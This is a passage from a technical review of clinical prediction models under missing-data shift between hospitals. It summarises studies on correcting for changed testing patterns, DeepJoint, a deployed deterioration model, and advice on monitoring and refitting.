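Zhou and colleagues define missingness shift strictly. The true values and outcomes have the same distribution in both places, and only the process that creates the gaps differs. They then prove that a model with missing indicators needs no correction in one important case, when gaps depend on nothing or only on columns without gaps, *x*_c. The risk given a patient's record is then

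P(*y* | record, *m*) = [P(*m* | *x*_c) · P(*y*, record)] / [P(*m* | *x*_c) · P(record)],

where "record" means the recorded values. Testing habits enter only through P(*m* | *x*_c), which cancels. If A had tested a random 20% of its patients, for instance, tested and untested patients would both have had a 5% risk, and the model would have been right at B too. In the example the factor does not cancel, because clinicians at A responded to signs of illness that the data omit. Even when it does cancel, a network may predict badly for combinations of tests that were rare or absent in its training data.

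Without indicators, the same shift can be very harmful. Zhou and colleagues study missing values that are stored as zeros and can't be distinguished from true zeros, as with unrecorded diagnoses. In one example, two columns contain the same information, but the first is almost always missing in the training data and the second is almost always missing in the new data. The linear model that best fits the training data uses only the second column, so on the new data it does no better than predicting the average for everyone. In another example, the model's error can be arbitrarily larger than the error from predicting the average.

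If such gaps occur completely at random, the developer can correct for them without knowing how many values are missing. Suppose 20% of patients at two hospitals have diabetes, but the records show 18% at the first and 12% at the second. The relative missingness rate is

*r* = 1 − 12/18 = 1/3.

Deleting a random third of the first hospital's diabetes codes makes its training data match the second hospital's records. Calculating that fraction doesn't require knowing the true diabetes rate of 20%. Deleting codes works only when the new hospital records less than the old one, because nobody can restore codes that were never entered.

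For linear models, Zhou and colleagues also give a formula that works in both directions. It multiplies the association between each input and the outcome by a correction factor, printed as *r* in the 2022 version. The factor should be 1 − *r*, because using *r* would make every weight zero if the two hospitals recorded data equally well.

In tests with artificial gaps and outcomes, deleting values helped both neural networks and linear models. On bank marketing data, the network's error, as a share of the outcome's variance, fell from 0.322 to 0.294, close to the 0.295 of a network trained on labelled data from the new setting. The researchers then used linear models to predict death within 48 hours at two eICU hospitals, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients, whose data had real gaps. The table shows the AUC.

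| Test hospital | Trained at the same hospital | Trained at the other, no correction | Trained at the other, values deleted | Trained at the other, linear formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 1 | 0.713 | 0.593 | 0.555 | 0.540 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.511 | 0.556 |

Both corrections made the transferred models worse. Zhou and colleagues point out that the hospitals probably had different patients and that doctors do not order tests at random, so the assumptions did not hold. They suggest using the method around a sudden change in record-keeping at a single hospital, where the patients before and after are similar.

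Stokes and colleagues extend the theory to MNAR data. A common way to adapt a model is to give more weight to training patients who resemble those at the new hospital. They prove that this alone fails when the MNAR process differs between hospitals, because the same recorded values then imply different risks. Their solution has three steps:

1. Impute the missing values separately at each hospital, with a method that models why they are missing.
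2. Train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' completed records apart, and use its output to weight the training patients.
3. Train the outcome model on the weighted patients.

The remaining prediction error depends on how close the imputed values are to the true ones. The method therefore relies on accurate imputation, even though the recorded data cannot confirm an MNAR model, as the first section explained. It also assumes that patients with the same true values and the same mask have the same risk at both hospitals. This assumption fails in the two-hospital example, where tested patients with normal lactate have a risk of 6.7% at A and 2.8% at B, a difference that perfect imputation would not remove.

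### Predicting the tests as well as the outcome

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, take a different approach that needs no data from the new setting. Their network, DeepJoint, receives laboratory values, the mask and the time since the previous measurement. A recurrent network condenses these into a summary of the patient, which three smaller networks use to predict:

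- how long the patient will survive
- when the next tests will take place
- which tests they will include

Training minimises (1 − *α*) × survival loss + *α* × observation loss, where *α* was 0.1 or 0.3. Jeanselme and colleagues hope that a summary which must also account for clinicians' testing will be less sensitive to small changes in that testing. Their supporting theorem covers only infinitesimal changes, and they acknowledge that real differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small.

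The researchers tested DeepJoint on 31,692 MIMIC-III patients, using 21 laboratory tests from the first day in intensive care. The public data come from one hospital and have shuffled dates, so they compared patients admitted on weekdays with those admitted between Friday and Sunday evening. Clinicians ordered fewer glucose tests at weekends (2.46 per patient against 3.32) but slightly more sodium tests (2.01 against 1.88). The researchers trained each model on one set of patients and tested it on both, with training sets of equal size. The table shows the C-index, which extends the AUC to survival times.

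| Model | Weekend patients, trained on weekends | Weekend patients, trained on weekdays | Weekday patients, trained on weekdays | Weekday patients, trained on weekends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepJoint | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.726 |
| Same inputs, predicts survival only | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| GRU-D | 0.692 | 0.672 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Values only | 0.687 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
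| Values only, averaged by hour | 0.680 | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Last values plus test counts | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.722 |

DeepJoint's performance did not fall when it was transferred between weekday and weekend patients in either direction. The weekend results have standard deviations of about 0.02, so most differences there could be due to chance. The weekday results are more precise, with standard deviations of about 0.006. On weekday patients, performance fell by 0.013 for the network that used the same inputs as DeepJoint but predicted only survival, and by 0.010 for the model with test counts, which had performed best in its own setting.

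Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the observation process makes models less transportable, but the evidence is mixed. On weekday patients, the C-index of the network that used only values fell by 0.022. The version that averaged those values by hour showed no drop, but it was less accurate to begin with. When patients were split at random, DeepJoint was slightly less accurate than the alternatives, with a C-index of 0.739 compared with 0.744 for the survival-only network and 0.748 for the model that used test counts.

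The weekend comparison involves different patients as well as different testing. Of those admitted at weekends, 15.2% died, compared with 12.7% of those admitted on weekdays. Missingness alone may therefore not explain the losses, and the study does not compare patient groups. The change in testing was also mild compared with the differences that might exist at another hospital.

### Moving models between hospitals and years

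Methods designed to make models work better in new settings have had little success with intensive care data. Jeanselme and colleagues cite one study in which several such methods failed to improve predictions of death across eICU hospitals, and another in which such methods failed to help across years in MIMIC. The amount of performance lost when a model is moved also varies. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the uncorrected model from the other hospital had an AUC 0.12 lower than the model trained locally at Hospital 1, but only 0.025 lower at Hospital 2.

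These results show that a good AUC at the original hospital does not guarantee a good one elsewhere, but they do not show how much of the drop comes from missing data. Hospitals can differ in their patients, treatments, equipment and recording habits, and in how a definition such as that of sepsis works in practice. Researchers could roughly estimate the effect of missing data with the deletion test described in the section on audits, by deleting values from the original hospital's records until their observation rates match the new hospital's.

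### A deterioration model in daily use

Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, studied CHARTwatch, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care on the general medicine wards of a large academic hospital. They compared a period before its introduction with one from late 2020 to mid-2022. The model detected a similar share of deteriorating patients regardless of age, sex, housing status or neighbourhood, but raised more false alarms among the oldest patients.

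The study did not vary the imputation or scaling, so it provides no evidence about whether preprocessing affected any group. Data on race were unavailable or unreliable, so the researchers used neighbourhood characteristics instead. Mortality among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, but the design cannot establish that the model caused the fall.

Staff recorded vital signs more often in every group after the model was introduced. The model came with a standard response to alerts, so using it probably changed what staff recorded. A network retrained on those records could learn that frequent readings are a sign of a previous alert, and would then partly be predicting the old model's output. If treatment after an alert succeeded, the correct warning would also look like a false alarm in the records.

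### Running the model

Before introducing the model, the hospital should settle four things:

1. Freeze the whole pipeline. Store the fill values, imputation model, scaling statistics, clipping limits and thresholds with the network, under one version number. Recalculating the mean at each hospital changes what every z-score means, as the section on normalisation explained.
2. Make sure the imputation works for one patient at a time. Catoire and colleagues note that multiple imputation generally cannot be run for a single new patient, so the developer needs a stored procedure that can.
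3. Use only values that staff would have had at the time. An archive may list a lactate result under the time of the blood sample, an hour before it reached the ward. Training data should use the time the result arrived.
4. Run the model silently on new patients before anyone acts on its predictions. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a tree-based warning score that researchers tested at 21 hospitals, first on past records and then on patients from 2023 and 2024.

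A model should distinguish a test whose result is pending from one that was never ordered. At hospital A, patients sent for a lactate test have a 15% risk, but a model that treats a pending result as "not measured" would give them a 2.5% risk until the result arrives. If one site takes longer to process samples, the model will underestimate the risk of patients there for longer. An extra input for "ordered, result pending" avoids this, provided that the training data include this status.

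### What to monitor, and how quickly it shows

For each patient group, the hospital should track observation rates, the time since the latest reading and average predicted risk, then add calibration and the false negative rate once outcomes are known. The ethics framework *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* recommends that developers document how actual patients differ from those in the training data. If the training data lack demographic information, it recommends comparing health outcomes between groups at the site where the model is used.

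Changes in testing show up much sooner than changes in outcomes. If hospital A starts measuring lactate in 25% of patients instead of 20%, while patients' health stays the same, the average predicted risk rises from 5% to 5.6%. The table shows roughly how long each change takes to exceed two standard errors.

| What the hospital monitors | Group with 1,000 patients a month | Group with 100 patients a month |
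| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation rate | Under 1 month | 3 months |
| Actual deaths against predicted deaths | 5 months | Over 4 years |

For a small group, a change in the observation rate may be the only usable warning. It is a good reason to check whether predictions have become worse, but it does not prove that they have.

Finding no statistically significant difference between groups is weak reassurance when there are few events. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model for a children's intensive care unit that detected 83% of critical events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The *p*-value was 0.07, and the paper reports that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". The confidence interval for Black patients, 33% to 81%, implies only about 16 events. With a 26-point gap and that much uncertainty, the hospital should collect more data and pool events over time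 instead of judging each period separately.

### When to refit

Once monitoring finds a change, the response depends on its cause:

| What has changed | Likely cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A variable disappears or its values jump | Software, units or a renamed test | Repair the data feed and keep the model |
| Observation rates, but not complete columns or death rates | New testing policy | Check every group, then refit if the policy is permanent |
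| Complete columns as well as observation rates | Different patients | Check calibration and FNR, and refit if they have worsened |
| Errors only | New treatments, or different outcome coding | Check the labels before refitting |

Rescaling the predicted risks is quicker than refitting but corrects only the average. At hospital B, dividing every prediction by three would give the right number of deaths, but the AUC would remain 0.5. Rescaling can also worsen predictions for a group whose predictions were correct. In the two-site example, the average predicted risk after the policy change is 10% and the actual risk is 5%. Halving every prediction would correct the overall average, but the main site's average would still be too high at 7.5%, and the second site's would fall from the correct 5% to 2.5%.

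A full refit repeats every step, including imputation and scaling, on records from after the change. This takes time, because it may be years before enough deaths have occurred in a small group. Until then, the hospital can use a simpler model that omits the affected input, or reserve some follow-up places for each site so that inflated risk estimates at one site do not take places from patients at the other. The hospital should decide in advance which changes trigger a refit, and repeat the group audit before replacing the old version.
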